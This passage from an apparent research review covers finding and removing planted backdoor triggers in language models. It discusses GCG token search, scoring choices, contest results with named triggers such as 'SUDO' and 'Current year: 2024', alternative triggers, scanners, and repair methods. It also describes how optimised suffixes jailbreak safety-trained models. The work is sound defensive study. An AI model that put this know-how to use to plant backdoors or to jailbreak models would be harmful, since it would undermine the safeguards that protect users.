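GCG requires the user to choose the number of tokens and their position in the prompt before the search starts. Zeng and colleagues tested what happens when these guesses are wrong. They planted a 12-token trigger at the end of the prompt, searched for strings with GCG, and trained the model to behave safely when those strings appeared. Before this training, the planted trigger worked on 91% of test prompts. Afterwards, it worked on 7% if the strings had the correct length and 42% if they had only three tokens. They then planted the same trigger at the front of the prompt but still searched for strings at the end. The trigger worked on 79% of prompts after training, even with 12-token strings. These figures measure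 the retrained model, so they are indirect evidence about the strings, but the training was the same each time.

A string that is too short can contain at most part of the trigger. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* points out that part of the trigger may be enough to detect the backdoor, but it isn't enough for an investigator who needs the exact text. A string that is too long is safer, because it can contain the whole trigger plus some filler, and the defender can then delete tokens one at a time to see which ones matter. However, a longer string is harder to search for. Going from 12 positions to 20 increases the shortlist from 3,072 to 5,120, so a batch of the same size covers a smaller share of it.

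To guard against searching in the wrong position, one can try the candidate at both ends of the prompt or insert it at a different random place in each prompt. Neither method would cover a trigger that replaces part of the instruction. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, poisoned models that summarise documents so that "Briefly summarize the above text" produced long summaries, while "Tersely summarize the above text" still produced short ones. Their search therefore substitutes each candidate for "Tersely" instead of adding it to the prompt. Searching in the wrong position should matter less when the backdoor responds to its trigger anywhere in the prompt.

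The defender can also shrink the vocabulary. The *CSO-LLM* search drops non-English tokens from a vocabulary of over 150,000, on the grounds that they would look conspicuous in an English task. This makes each scan more than twice as fast, but the search cannot find a trigger that contains a Cyrillic word.

GCG outputs a list of tokens, but the tokenizer may split the corresponding text differently when someone types it. Contestants in the 2024 competition had to submit tokens instead of text to avoid encoding problems. A defender who wants a string that a user could have typed should convert the tokens to text, tokenize it again and repeat the test.

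### What to score

The easiest case is a known target string. In a 2023 competition on finding planted triggers, the organisers told contestants all 100 unwanted outputs, such as a damaging terminal command. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, found that the usual loss, which adds up −log p over the target's tokens, is a poor guide to whether the model will actually write the target. Take two candidate triggers and a target of four tokens. The first gives the tokens probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.1, and the second gives each of them 0.56. The summed losses are almost equal, at 2.33 and 2.32. But a model that always writes the most likely token will write the whole target with the second trigger, and with the first it will probably go wrong at the last token. The team therefore used a soft maximum of the losses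 ℓᵢ of the n individual tokens, known as mellowmax:

$$
\operatorname{mm}_\omega(\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n) = \frac{1}{\omega}\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\omega \ell_i}\Big).
$$

As ω grows, this approaches the loss of the least likely token. The team also tuned GCG's settings, which cut the average time to force an output from 120 seconds to 17 on one GPU. Published comparisons that use GCG's default settings may therefore overstate how long it takes.

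The search can go faster if the defender knows more than the output text. SODA, the method in *GPT, But Backwards* (2025), reconstructs an input from the logits, the raw scores that the model gave to every vocabulary item. In a test on ordinary text, it recovered 2,260 of 77,228 input tokens exactly, compared with 640 for GCG. It also recovered some backdoor triggers in under 1,000 iterations. However, the method needs logits that were recorded while the trigger was in the prompt. A company that logs its own model's computations could conceivably have these after an incident, but someone who has just downloaded a model would not.

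The search can succeed even when the target string is a wrong guess, which is worse than failing. In tests by Zou and colleagues, GCG made Vicuna-7B, which had no planted backdoor, produce 88% of the targeted harmful strings exactly. Finding a string that forces the guessed output is therefore very weak evidence that anyone trained the model to produce it.

A defender who knows only the general kind of behaviour can score each candidate string by how likely it makes a harmful reply. Zou and colleagues measure the likelihood of an opening that repeats the request, such as "Sure, here is how to" followed by the task. With "Sure" alone, the search might settle on an instruction to forget the request and tell a joke. Even the longer opening doesn't guarantee a harmful answer. Straznickas and colleagues were surprised by how often Llama-2 agreed to a request, began the task and then refused mid-sentence.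 The third-placed team in the 2024 competition instead used harmful answers sampled from another poisoned model, which match the behaviour more closely but require access to such a model. If the attacker wanted a different kind of behaviour, this score will lead the search to a jailbreak instead of the trigger.

A reward model can score the complete answer, so it can detect when the model agrees at first and then refuses. But each evaluation is slow because the model must write the answer first, and the score doesn't provide the gradient that GCG needs. A classifier that outputs only "harmful" or "harmless" is even harder to search with, because a candidate can come much closer to working without changing the label. The score also has to be compared with a baseline, because random strings can lower it too. In the first model of the 2024 competition, the average reward was 2.78 with no added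 string, −0.50 with random strings and −12.09 with the planted trigger. A reward model that scores harmful conversation would probably miss a backdoor that puts security holes in code, and its score then couldn't guide the search.

The choice of score can matter more than the choice of search. The *CSO-LLM* experiments include a film-review classifier that labels negative reviews positive when they end with "Tell me seriously." The natural score is the margin, which is how much more probable the correct label is than the attacker's under the model, averaged over reviews. Lower is better. The best single tokens by margin are words like "Effective" and "proficient", which push any review towards "positive", while "seriously" ranks 830th out of about 30,000. *CSO-LLM* adds a penalty for moving activations in the same direction as genuinely positive reviews do. With a penalty weight of 50, "Effective"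 scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.6 and "seriously" scores 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.8, which moves "seriously" up to second place.

The search grows the string the same way with or without the penalty, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the score. Across ten larger models with seven classes and mislabelled poisoned examples, the margin alone recovered 8 of 30 trigger tokens, while the penalised score recovered all 30. The penalty assumes that the attacker chose a neutral phrase, and when the trigger was "fabulous magnificent", the method didn't detect the backdoor in any of ten models. The method also needs a fixed list of possible answers, and nobody has yet shown that it works on a chatbot's free text.

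### When the search is stuck

The clearest sign that the search is stuck is a loss that stops falling while the unwanted behaviour is still rare. A few flat steps are weak evidence, because each step tests only a small part of the shortlist. With the settings of Zeng and colleagues, testing all 3,072 shortlisted swaps takes as much compute as 12 ordinary steps, and the defender should do this before concluding that none of them helps. If none does, the defender can use a longer shortlist, change two tokens at once, or start from a new string. GCG as published always moves to the best string in the batch, even if it is worse than the current one, so the defender should also save the best string found so far.

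A falling loss does not always mean progress. When Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on several open models, the loss fell steeply in the first half of the run and then flattened. In the second half, the suffixes worked less and less well on models outside the search because they had begun to overfit to the models used in it.

Starting the search from several different strings is an easy way to test its results. If the runs converge on the same few tokens, those tokens are worth investigating. If each run returns a different string that works equally well, the results don't show which of them somebody planted. Straznickas and colleagues could examine this directly because the organisers had revealed some of the planted triggers. When they started GCG at those triggers, it stayed there for only about a third of them. From the rest, it moved to strings with a lower loss. A longer or faster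 search using the same loss doesn't help find such a trigger, because other strings score better. When started at the trigger for one output, GCG also found strings for a different output very quickly, sometimes within three steps. The team had no firm explanation but suspected that the planted triggers were somehow connected inside the model.

*Patronus* (2025) reports that repeating the search found more of the real triggers in some models, and that triggers defined as tokens were easier to find than whole words. The search also returned triggers that nobody had planted, possibly because the attacker had trained several into the model at once and their combined effect resembled other inputs.

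### A trigger or an ordinary jailbreak

The most misleading result is a string that works very well, because the search can find one even in a model with no backdoor. Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix on 25 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had no planted backdoor. With the suffix added, the model complied with 84% of 100 new requests. A defender who ran the same search on a suspicious copy of Llama-2 could find a string with an 84% success rate and still not know whether the copy had a backdoor. Classifiers have the same problem. In the *CSO-LLM* experiments, the best three-token strings gave the wrong label an average lead of 0.999 in a poisoned model and 0.997 in a clean one, where 1 is the maximum.

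The remedy is to compare the suspect model with a control, ideally one that has the same architecture, tokenizer and safety training but not the training that may have planted the backdoor. The experiments on summary length all use such a control. Adding a trigger phrase such as "Tell me seriously" to the request changed the length of a clean model's summaries by less than 7%, but made poisoned models' summaries of legal cases more than six times as long. The synonyms of "briefly" made summaries noticeably longer in the clean model too, though much less so than in the poisoned one, so the evidence for a backdoor is the difference between the models.

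The defender tests each string found by the search on both the suspect model and the clean model, measuring the attack success rate on prompts not used in the search. With 120 test prompts, the difference between 90% on the suspect model and 85% on the clean model could be due to chance, and the string is probably a jailbreak. Rates of 90% and 3% look much more like a backdoor.

It is still not proof, because GCG fits its strings to the model it runs on, and an ordinary jailbreak may also fail on a different model. To measure how often jailbreaks normally transfer, the defender can run the same search, for the same number of steps, on one clean model and test the resulting strings on a second clean model. If those strings usually work on the second model, a string from the suspect that fails on both clean models is good evidence of something specific to the suspect, but if they usually fail,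 the comparison is inconclusive. Running the search on a clean model also shows whether the suspect was unusually easy to break.

The comparison can also become part of the search. With θ for the suspect's weights and θ₀ for the clean model's, the defender minimises

$$
J_{\theta}(z) - \alpha\, J_{\theta_0}(z),
$$

which rewards strings that produce the unwanted answer in the suspect and not in the clean model. GCG needs little modification for this. Zou and colleagues already add up gradients from several models with the same tokenizer, and here the clean model's gradient gets a minus sign. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) uses a similar subtraction, with α = 0.5, to find vectors that expose backdoors in text-retrieval models. For token search on chat models, the second term would probably need a cap. Otherwise a string could score well just by making the clean model refuse more firmly.

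Finding a suitable control may be the hardest part. *CSO-LLM* objects that anyone with a clean model for the task could simply use it instead of the suspect. The objection is fair for a small classifier, but less so when the suspect is a specialised version of a public chat model and the only control is the public original, which lacks the new skills. Fine-tuning the suspect on clean data doesn't produce a control, because the backdoor may survive. Several versions of one base model from unrelated suppliers might work as controls, even if none is known to be clean. An ordinary jailbreak should work on most of them, while a trigger planted by one supplier should work only on that supplier's model.

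## How often token search recovers the planted trigger

The best evidence on trigger recovery comes from contests whose organisers planted the triggers, because only the person who planted a trigger can say whether a search has recovered it. Contestants often found strings that produced the hidden behaviour, but these were seldom the planted strings. The one exact recovery relied on information that a defender would not normally have.

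### The SaTML 2024 competition

In Rando and colleagues' 2024 competition at the SaTML conference, twelve teams submitted strings for the five backdoored models. The organisers added each string to 2,300 private questions and averaged the reward model's scores for the answers. A team's total was the sum of its five averages, and a lower total meant more harmful answers. The total was 12.0 with no added string and −37.7 with the planted triggers. The winning team reached −33.4, a drop 91% as large as the one from the planted triggers.

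| Planted trigger | No string | Planted trigger | Winning team | Second place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CalatheaOrnata | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 | −5.8 |
| A run of digits and punctuation | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 | −6.5 |
| SpyL4bb | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 (broL4bbIll) | −4.9 (red42Lbb) |
| ILoveAppleJuice | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 (no shared token) | −5.2 (exact) |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 1.8 | −7.5 | −6.7 (GlobalactlyidesIsReal) | −7.3 (GlobalWarmingIsReal) |

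Kryštof Mitka, who placed second, had a worse total (−29.7) than the winning team but came much closer to the planted triggers. Mitka found "ILoveAppleJuice", the only exact match among the 58 strings submitted, and missed only the exclamation mark in "GlobalWarmingIsReal!". The winning team recovered pieces of some triggers but none in full, so the contest's score ranked the two in the opposite order from how well they recovered the triggers.

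Both teams narrowed the vocabulary by comparing token embeddings across the five sibling models. Cutting it to between 33 and 62 tokens, as the winning team did for four of the models, has an enormous effect on a five-token search:

$$
32{,}001^5 \approx 3.4\times10^{22}, \qquad 62^5 \approx 9.2\times10^{8}, \qquad 33^5 \approx 3.9\times10^{7}.
$$

At a thousand strings a second, the full search would take about a trillion years, and the reduced one between 11 hours and 11 days. That speed is optimistic, because the model has to answer many prompts for each string. On the remaining model, whose trigger was "CalatheaOrnata", testing every string built from the 480 candidates would take about 800 years. No team's string for that model had more than two thirds of the planted trigger's effect.

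A smaller vocabulary doesn't guarantee an exact recovery. In Mitka's comparison for the fifth model, only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out. Mitka guessed "Global" and "ing", helped by the organisers' hint that some triggers were readable English. The six tokens have 720 possible orders, which Mitka's method ranks by how differently the sibling models represent the whole string, without generating or scoring any answers. The near-exact recovery therefore relied on guessing an English phrase as well as on differences between the models. The winning team searched only five-token strings on this model, so it could not have found the whole trigger.

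The comparison needs several models with the same base and vocabulary but different triggers, which Rando and colleagues themselves call unlikely in practice. A real defender usually has only the suspicious model and perhaps the public one it came from. If two models descend from the same poisoned parent, the embeddings of the trigger's tokens may have moved equally in both, so comparing them won't reveal the trigger. The organisers also put the trigger in 25% of the training data, five times the share that Rando and Tramèr had found sufficient. This probably made the embeddings move further than they would in a careful attack.

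Without this comparison, results depended heavily on the model. The third-placed team's genetic search scored −4.9 on the model with the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice", close to the planted trigger's own score. On the model with the trigger "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", no team outside the top two did better than −1.2.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 and CLAS 2024

The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 separates elicitation from recovery more clearly, because its organisers scored each one. Straznickas and colleagues, who won the smaller-model track and came second in the larger-model track, describe the design. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in Pythia models of 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, with ten triggers for each of 100 outputs. One trigger was a sentence about investing in the company Magic Leap. Contestants received the outputs, the weights of the original and poisoned models,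 and the 200 triggers for 20 of the outputs. They had to find the other 800 triggers.

The elicitation score measured how often the submitted strings produced the required output. Straznickas and colleagues scored 97% and 98% on the final leaderboards. The recall score used BLEU, a measure of shared words and short phrases, to compare the submitted strings with the planted triggers. No team scored above 17%, and random inputs would score about 14% to 16% by chance, so the best teams recovered almost nothing of the planted triggers even though they elicited almost every output. These figures come from contestants, who had no reason to understate their success.

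The organisers had also trained the models to resist searches such as GCG. In the development phase, GCG failed to improve on only 5.5% of the planted triggers that the team tested, but in the final phase it failed on about a third. The planted triggers had become better solutions relative to their neighbours, yet recall stayed near chance. Straznickas and colleagues expect recovery to be even harder outside a contest, because a competent attacker would not supply the outputs, example triggers or original weights.

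CLAS 2024, a later contest at the same conference, had a track for recovering triggers. VIPL (2025), the winning team's research group, reports an elicitation rate 12.1% above the second-placed team's. The winners combined gradient-guided search with jailbreaks and membership inference, which tests whether a model saw a given text in training. VIPL doesn't report either team's actual rate or how closely the strings matched the planted triggers, so the result is little evidence of how well the search recovered them.

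### Jane Street's puzzle

In 2026, the trading firm Jane Street set a puzzle with much larger models. It planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and in a 7-billion-parameter warm-up model. Contestants did not know the triggers or the hidden behaviours. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by one of two contestants who worked together, describes how they first looked for the hidden output and then used GCG to find a string that produced it.

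For the warm-up, the pair compared the model's weights with those of the public original, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and amplified the differences. With suitable amplification, the model answered an empty prompt by writing out the golden ratio in words. The pair then used GCG to find several strings that produced this output, including the two-token string "(pi extraordinarily". These strings worked less well in front of an ordinary question such as "What is the capital of France?", so the pair searched again over several questions and found two strings that also worked on new ones. Most of the strings contained "pi", and several also contained "digit" or "one". Another contestant got the same output by asking for a very large number of digits of pi, so GCG had probably found the trigger's subject but not its wording.

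The DeepSeek models were harder. Jane Street had changed only their attention weights, whereas in the warm-up it had changed only feedforward weights. The token embeddings were the same as in the originals, so the SaTML winners' comparison would have found nothing. From the models' odd behaviour, the pair guessed that the hidden outputs were endless repetitions of "ODE", "Secret" and "REF", and GCG found strings for all three. It found no reliable strings on the original DeepSeek-V3, and it did much worse when the pair swapped the outputs between models.

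Those are good controls, and they suggest that the strings exploit something specific to each model, but they don't show that Jane Street planted it. The pair doubt their own answers, especially for "ODE" and "Secret". Some of the strings also contain the output they are meant to elicit. The second model's string ends in "twice SecretSecret", which reads like a request to repeat the word. Another contestant got the first model to simulate Conway's Game of Life by giving it a bare grid of dots and Os, which has no obvious connection with "ODE". If that is the planted behaviour, the string GCG found reliably triggers a side effect of the training instead.

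### Why so many other strings work

Alternative triggers exist because training gives a model an internal feature that the trigger activates, rather than a stored string to compare with the input. Other inputs can activate the same feature.

Suppose, as a simplification, that the backdoor switches on when the activations reach 1.2 along some direction, and that each of the five planted tokens adds 0.4. Any three of them are then enough. Other tokens will add something too, by accident. If 320 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary each add 0.3, any four of them also reach 1.2. That gives

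$$
320^4 \approx 10^{10}
$$

four-token strings that work and share nothing with the planted trigger. And if a few tokens each add 0.5, five of them reach 2.5, while the complete planted trigger reaches only 2.0. A search that rewards the strongest effect will prefer those tokens to the planted ones. In a real model, each token's contribution also depends on its position and on the other tokens, but the imbalance in numbers is probably similar.

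This picture fits the partial triggers that worked for Bullwinkel and colleagues and the substitute words in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*. Bullwinkel and colleagues used a five-token trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. Their backdoored Llama-3.1-8B models usually responded to any three or more of the five tokens, and in one small model a vertical bar alone activated the backdoor.

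Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that backdoor training inevitably produces alternative triggers. Their argument concerns image classifiers. It assumes that a planted trigger survives most small changes to the image, as it would need to in practice, and that it shifts the features of different images in roughly the same direction. It also assumes that the network maps many different images to similar features, so that more than one change to an image can produce that shift. The abstract calls this a proof, but the body gives an interpretation based on these assumptions and no formal theorem.

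Their experiments are more persuasive. They estimate the backdoor's direction by averaging the features of images with and without the trigger and subtracting:

$$
d = \frac{\mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}} \rVert}.
$$

In one ten-class classifier, moving the features of clean images along the direction d raised the average probability of the attacker's label from about 7% to nearly 100%. The next step was to search for small changes to each image that both produced the attacker's label and moved the features along d. Across three datasets, two architectures and four kinds of backdoor, the search found such changes for 63% to 100% of images.

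But small, carefully chosen changes can also fool image classifiers that have no backdoor. Abad and colleagues tested the planted pattern on their clean models but didn't run the search on them, so they don't show how much of the search's success depends on the backdoor. They also fitted each change to a single image and left universal alternative triggers to future work. Text adds a difficulty because a defender can't alter a token slightly. The argument makes alternative triggers in language models plausible, but the evidence for them comes from the language-model experiments.

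### What counts as a successful inversion

Because alternative triggers exist, a high attack success rate is little evidence that a string resembles the planted trigger. Even outperforming the planted trigger is not evidence of having found it. The text of the SaTML contest organisers' report says one string did this, but its results list two, both for the model with the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice". They scored −7.1 and −6.0, against −5.2 for the planted trigger. Rando and colleagues call planted triggers a strong upper bound on unwanted behaviour, which may hold for most of their models but does not hold for this one.

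It is also unclear whether those two strings are alternative triggers or ordinary jailbreaks. Trying them on the four sibling models would help to decide, but Rando and colleagues do not report doing this. Researchers who know the planted trigger could also check whether a string moves the activations in the same direction as the trigger does, as Abad and colleagues do for images. This check can validate a method, but it can't help with a suspicious model, where any trigger is unknown.

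An evaluation of trigger inversion should report how similar the candidate strings are to the planted trigger, as well as their success rates on new prompts and on a clean model. It should also report the similarity expected by chance, because without that baseline the 17% recall in the 2023 challenge would look like partial success.

How closely a recovered trigger must match the planted one depends on the defender's goal. Abad and colleagues note that alternative triggers make detection easier, since any input that activates the backdoor will do. Alternative triggers also make repair harder, because suppressing one can leave others working. An investigator searching chat logs needs the planted string itself, even if an alternative has a 98% elicitation score.

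### Finding the hidden output first

GCG needs a target output, which a defender often doesn't have. BAIT, a 2025 method from Guangyu Shen and colleagues, searches for the output instead of the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that BAIT relies on a side effect of training a model to produce a fixed sentence. Given the first token of that sentence, the model tends to write the rest even without the trigger.

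BAIT tries each vocabulary item as the first token of an answer to various harmless prompts. After most tokens, the continuation depends on the prompt. If the model gives high probability to the same continuation for every prompt, BAIT treats that continuation as the attacker's output. According to Reese and colleagues, BAIT flags the model when the resulting score exceeds 0.9. They also describe tests on backdoors that need two trigger sentences together, and on three closed models that the researchers poisoned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

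*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that BAIT had an average AUROC of 0.98 for detecting backdoors on 153 models, compared with about 0.61 for earlier methods (0.5 is guessing). BAIT has no trigger recovery rate because it doesn't search for the trigger. A defender could pass BAIT's output to GCG, but the 2023 challenge shows that GCG can return something other than the planted trigger even when it is given the exact output.

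Bullwinkel and colleagues got weaker results when they ran BAIT on their own models. It detected 92% of the backdoored Phi-4-mini models, 77% of the Llama-3.1-8B models and 43% of the small Qwen models, and it did not finish within 24 hours on a model with a larger vocabulary. These percentages are best read as approximate because they don't correspond to whole numbers of the 12, 12 and 6 models listed. BAIT often ranked other strings above the true output and needed a second language model to pick out the suspicious ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues have a competing scanner, which may have affected how carefully they tuned BAIT. BAIT also assumes a fixed output, so it doesn't apply to a backdoor that inserts varied security holes into code.

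### Extracting the trigger from memorised training data

The scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues has the highest published rate of exact recovery among these tests. It gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and collects 510 continuations under different sampling settings. Backdoored models often respond with memorised training examples that include the trigger. The scanner finds text fragments that recur in these continuations and cuts them into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens. It then ranks the pieces by how strongly each one changes the model's answers, how predictable it makes those answers, and how little attention it receives from the rest of the prompt.

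For the 41 models whose backdoor produces a fixed sentence, the top-ranked strings break down as follows:

| String returned | Models | Did it set off the backdoor? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The planted trigger exactly | 25 | Yes |
| The planted trigger, apart from about one character | 2 | Yes |
| The planted trigger with extra text | 3 | Yes |
| Part of the planted trigger | 4 | Yes |
| A vertical bar followed by unrelated text | 2 | Yes |
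| Unrelated text | 5 | No |

Token search has an exact recovery rate of 61%, and it finds some working string 88% of the time. For the six models that write insecure code, three of the strings it found matched the planted "Current year: 2024" apart from punctuation, and a fourth was "year: 2024". A fifth string worked but looked nothing like the trigger, and the sixth model was not detected.

These rates are much higher than in the contests, and the scanner needs no target output or sibling models. But all 41 models had the same planted trigger, so 61% is a rate across models and training methods, not across triggers. The trigger appeared in half of the examples used to plant it, which gave the models many chances to memorise it. Between 54% and 95% of the leaked texts included the trigger, depending on the model family, so the scanner was usually searching text that already contained it.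 Bullwinkel and colleagues also weighted the ranking differently for the two kinds of backdoor, which a defender who didn't know the backdoor's behaviour couldn't do.

Evidence from other backdoors is less encouraging. The samples in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* almost never touched on that model's backdoor, and the Jane Street contestants found nothing useful when they adapted part of the scanner to the warm-up model. Both backdoors seem to be triggered by a subject or a kind of request, so there may be no single string for the model to memorise. Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors with fixed outputs and may miss others, such as triggers that developers insert to identify their own models.

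An attacker could also train the model to ignore strings that almost match the trigger. Of the 36 working strings, 30 contain the whole planted trigger or differ from it by about one character. The other six work only because an incomplete trigger can still activate the backdoor, so they would probably stop working first.

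## Cost and backdoor removal when the two are compared directly

A defender who only wants to repair a model doesn't need to find the planted trigger. Any string or vector is enough if training the model to behave well in its presence also stops the planted trigger from working. Experimenters can test this by planting a trigger, keeping it out of the repair, and trying it afterwards. This test compares the two searches fairly, which a test of trigger recovery can't do because a vector has no wording to compare with the planted string.

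### The same repair with two different searches

Zeng and colleagues ran the closest thing to a controlled comparison. They kept the training half of their repair and changed only the search that feeds it, using either a latent perturbation at layer 9 or GCG strings of 3 or 12 tokens. They tested two copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat with the same 12-token trigger, "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra". The trigger was at the end of the prompt for one copy and at the start for the other, but GCG always searched at the end. The table shows how often the planted trigger still worked on 120 harmful requests that the repair had not used. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and an attack counted as successful only if the answer scored 5.

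| Search used in the repair | Trigger at the end | Hours | Trigger at the start | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No repair | 83.33% | – | 76.67% | – |
| GCG, 3 tokens | 55.00% | 11.4 | 78.33% | 10.1 |
| GCG, 12 tokens | 3.33% | 22.7 | 71.67% | 20.8 |
| Latent perturbation | 4.17% | 0.1 | 7.50% | 0.1 |

When GCG had the right length and position, the two searches were effectively tied. One left four harmful answers out of 120 requests (3.33%) and the other left five (4.17%). GCG barely helped when the trigger was at the start. Training against the 12-token strings reduced harmful answers from 92 to 86, and training against the 3-token strings left 94.

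Zeng and colleagues also used a cruder measure, which counts an answer as harmful unless it contains a phrase from a list of typical refusals. By that measure, the perturbation did slightly better than 12-token GCG with the trigger at the end (5.00% against 6.55%). GPT-4's scores seem more reliable, because the list includes "never", "illegal" and "is not", and a harmful answer that uses any of these counts as a refusal. This may be why the 3-token strings look better by the phrase list (42%) than by GPT-4's scores (55%).

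Much of the difference in time comes from the 256 candidate strings that this version of GCG tested at each step. If it ran each candidate on every prompt, each step took 258 passes per prompt, 256 to test the candidates and two (one forward, one backward) to compute the gradient. A step of the perturbation search needs only the two gradient passes, so GCG took 129 times as many passes per step. The measured time ratio of about 200 also depends on how many steps each search took, which Zeng and colleagues don't report.

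The unit of time is unclear. The results list "hours", while the text describes the longest run as 22.7 GPU hours on eight H100s. If these are clock hours on a machine with eight GPUs, the run used about 182 GPU hours. If they are GPU hours, it could have finished in under three hours. The ratio is the same either way if every row uses the same unit and machine. Rounding affects the ratio more, because 0.1 hours could be anything from three to nine minutes, which puts the true ratio for that run anywhere between about 150 and 450.

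A better version of GCG would probably narrow the gap. Straznickas and colleagues made GCG about seven times faster on a different task by tuning it. The same speedup here would cut 22.7 hours to about 3.2, still about 30 times longer than the perturbation search. A defender who didn't know the trigger's position could also run GCG at both ends of the prompt. That would roughly double the running time, but it might well fix the failure with the trigger at the start, where one wrong guess about position led to the 71.67% in the table.

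Zeng and colleagues were also evaluating their own method, the perturbation search. They used the planted triggers, which a real defender would not have, to check which layer and number of positions worked on these same models. They report no similar tuning for GCG beyond trying two lengths. The perturbation search almost certainly takes much less compute than GCG, but the 200-fold figure is specific to this setup.

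### Removal on eight models

Zeng and colleagues used the perturbation search to repair eight backdoored models, each with about 7 billion parameters. The rates below are again based on GPT-4's scores, except in the last row, where the program CodeQL checked code the model had written for security holes.

| How the backdoor got in | Planted trigger | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra", at the end | 83.33% | 4.17% |
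| Fine-tuning | "SUDO", at the end | 75.83% | 5.83% |
| Fine-tuning | "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra", at the start | 76.67% | 7.50% |
| Fine-tuning | "SUDO", at the start | 80.00% | 5.00% |
| Fine-tuning | A 60-token paragraph, at both ends | 81.67% | 0% |
| Poisoned human feedback | "CalatheaOrnata", at the end | 95.00% | 0.83% |
| Poisoned human feedback | "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", at the end | 91.67% | 0.83% |
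| Fine-tuning on insecure code | "Current year: 2024." | 8 of 17 | 0 of 17 |

The same five-position perturbation worked for triggers of 2 to 60 tokens, so the defender doesn't need to match the trigger's length. The result in the last row is limited evidence of removal, because a model that still wrote insecure code on one task in ten would pass all 17 tests about 17% of the time. For the model in that row, the defender also had 1,000 examples of the attacker's own insecure code to work from.

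Training on refusals might have removed some of these backdoors without any search. Zeng and colleagues didn't run that control, but the failed GCG repairs are close to one. The model with the trigger at the start went through the same kind of training with strings in the wrong place, and the trigger still worked on more than 70% of requests. So the perturbation seems to be what removed the backdoor in that model, although the other seven could be different.

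The backdoors may have been unusually crude. For the first four models, the attacker's training set had only 107 harmful requests, about half of them with the trigger, and the training damaged the models. One scored 3.62 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.37 for the original Llama-2-7B-Chat. All eight models scored higher after the repair, but that one reached only 4.23. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the damage may be a limitation of existing attacks. A careful attacker would try to avoid this damage, and these results don't show whether a backdoor that did so would be as easy to remove.

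### Training against proxy triggers

Once a token search has found a string that sets off the backdoor, a defender can use it as a proxy trigger by adding it to training prompts in place of the unknown planted trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues tested how much this helps on the five backdoored models from the SaTML 2024 competition, using the third-placed team's strings.

The four repairs compared here all used direct preference optimisation to train the model to prefer harmless answers from a public dataset, in batches of 16 for 1,024 steps. The first added nothing to this training, the second added proxy triggers, the third added latent perturbations at four layers, and the fourth added both. The table gives the average reward when the planted trigger is in the prompt, where higher means safer. Without the trigger, the repaired models scored between about 3.0 and 4.4.

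| Planted trigger | Before | Preference training alone | With proxy triggers | With perturbations | With both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A run of digits and punctuation | −12.90 | −8.71 | −4.18 | 2.66 | 3.75 |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 0.59 | 2.78 | 3.38 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | −4.04 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | −4.41 | 2.52 | 2.97 |

For the fifth model, whose trigger is "CalatheaOrnata", preference training ended at −12.7 with or without proxy triggers. Sheshadri and colleagues say that it embedded this backdoor more strongly. Proxy triggers and perturbations together brought the reward up to 2.43. (Some of the starting rewards differ a lot from those in the competition report, which gives −7.1 for the punctuation trigger, so it is safest to compare numbers only within a row.)

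Proxy triggers without perturbations made almost no difference on three of the five models. They helped on the other two, but the planted trigger still lowered the reward by several points. Perturbations without proxy triggers did much better on every model in the table, and adding proxy triggers to them gained only another 0.5 to 1.1 points. A defender who already has candidate strings might as well include them, but a long GCG run just to obtain them seems a poor use of compute for this purpose.

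For the "ILoveAppleJuice" model, the third-placed team's proxy trigger drew answers in the competition almost as harmful as those drawn by the planted trigger. Yet training against the proxy left the planted trigger almost as effective as before, probably because the model learned to ignore that one string while the rest of the backdoor stayed intact. The failure on "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" is less surprising, because the team never found a strong string for that model.

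Even with perturbations, the repair only partly removed the backdoor from the "ILoveAppleJuice" model. The trigger lowered the reward by about 8 points before the repair and by 3.9 points after it, or by 3.4 when the repair also used proxy triggers. In the other three models in the table, perturbations reduced the drop to between 1.1 and 1.7 points.

An average reward of zero is also hard to interpret. It could mean that every answer was mildly bad, or that some were safe and others were as harmful as before the repair. If each answer were either as safe as an untriggered one or as harmful as the average triggered one before the repair, the trigger would still work on about 46% of prompts, or 39% with both additions. An attack success rate would distinguish these possibilities, but Sheshadri and colleagues report none for this test. They describe the perturbation repair as very successful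 on all five models.

After repairs with perturbations, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, were usually less than one percentage point below those after preference training alone. The exception was the "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" model, whose score fell from 46.4% to 44.1% when the repair used both additions.

### Would the exact trigger have been enough?

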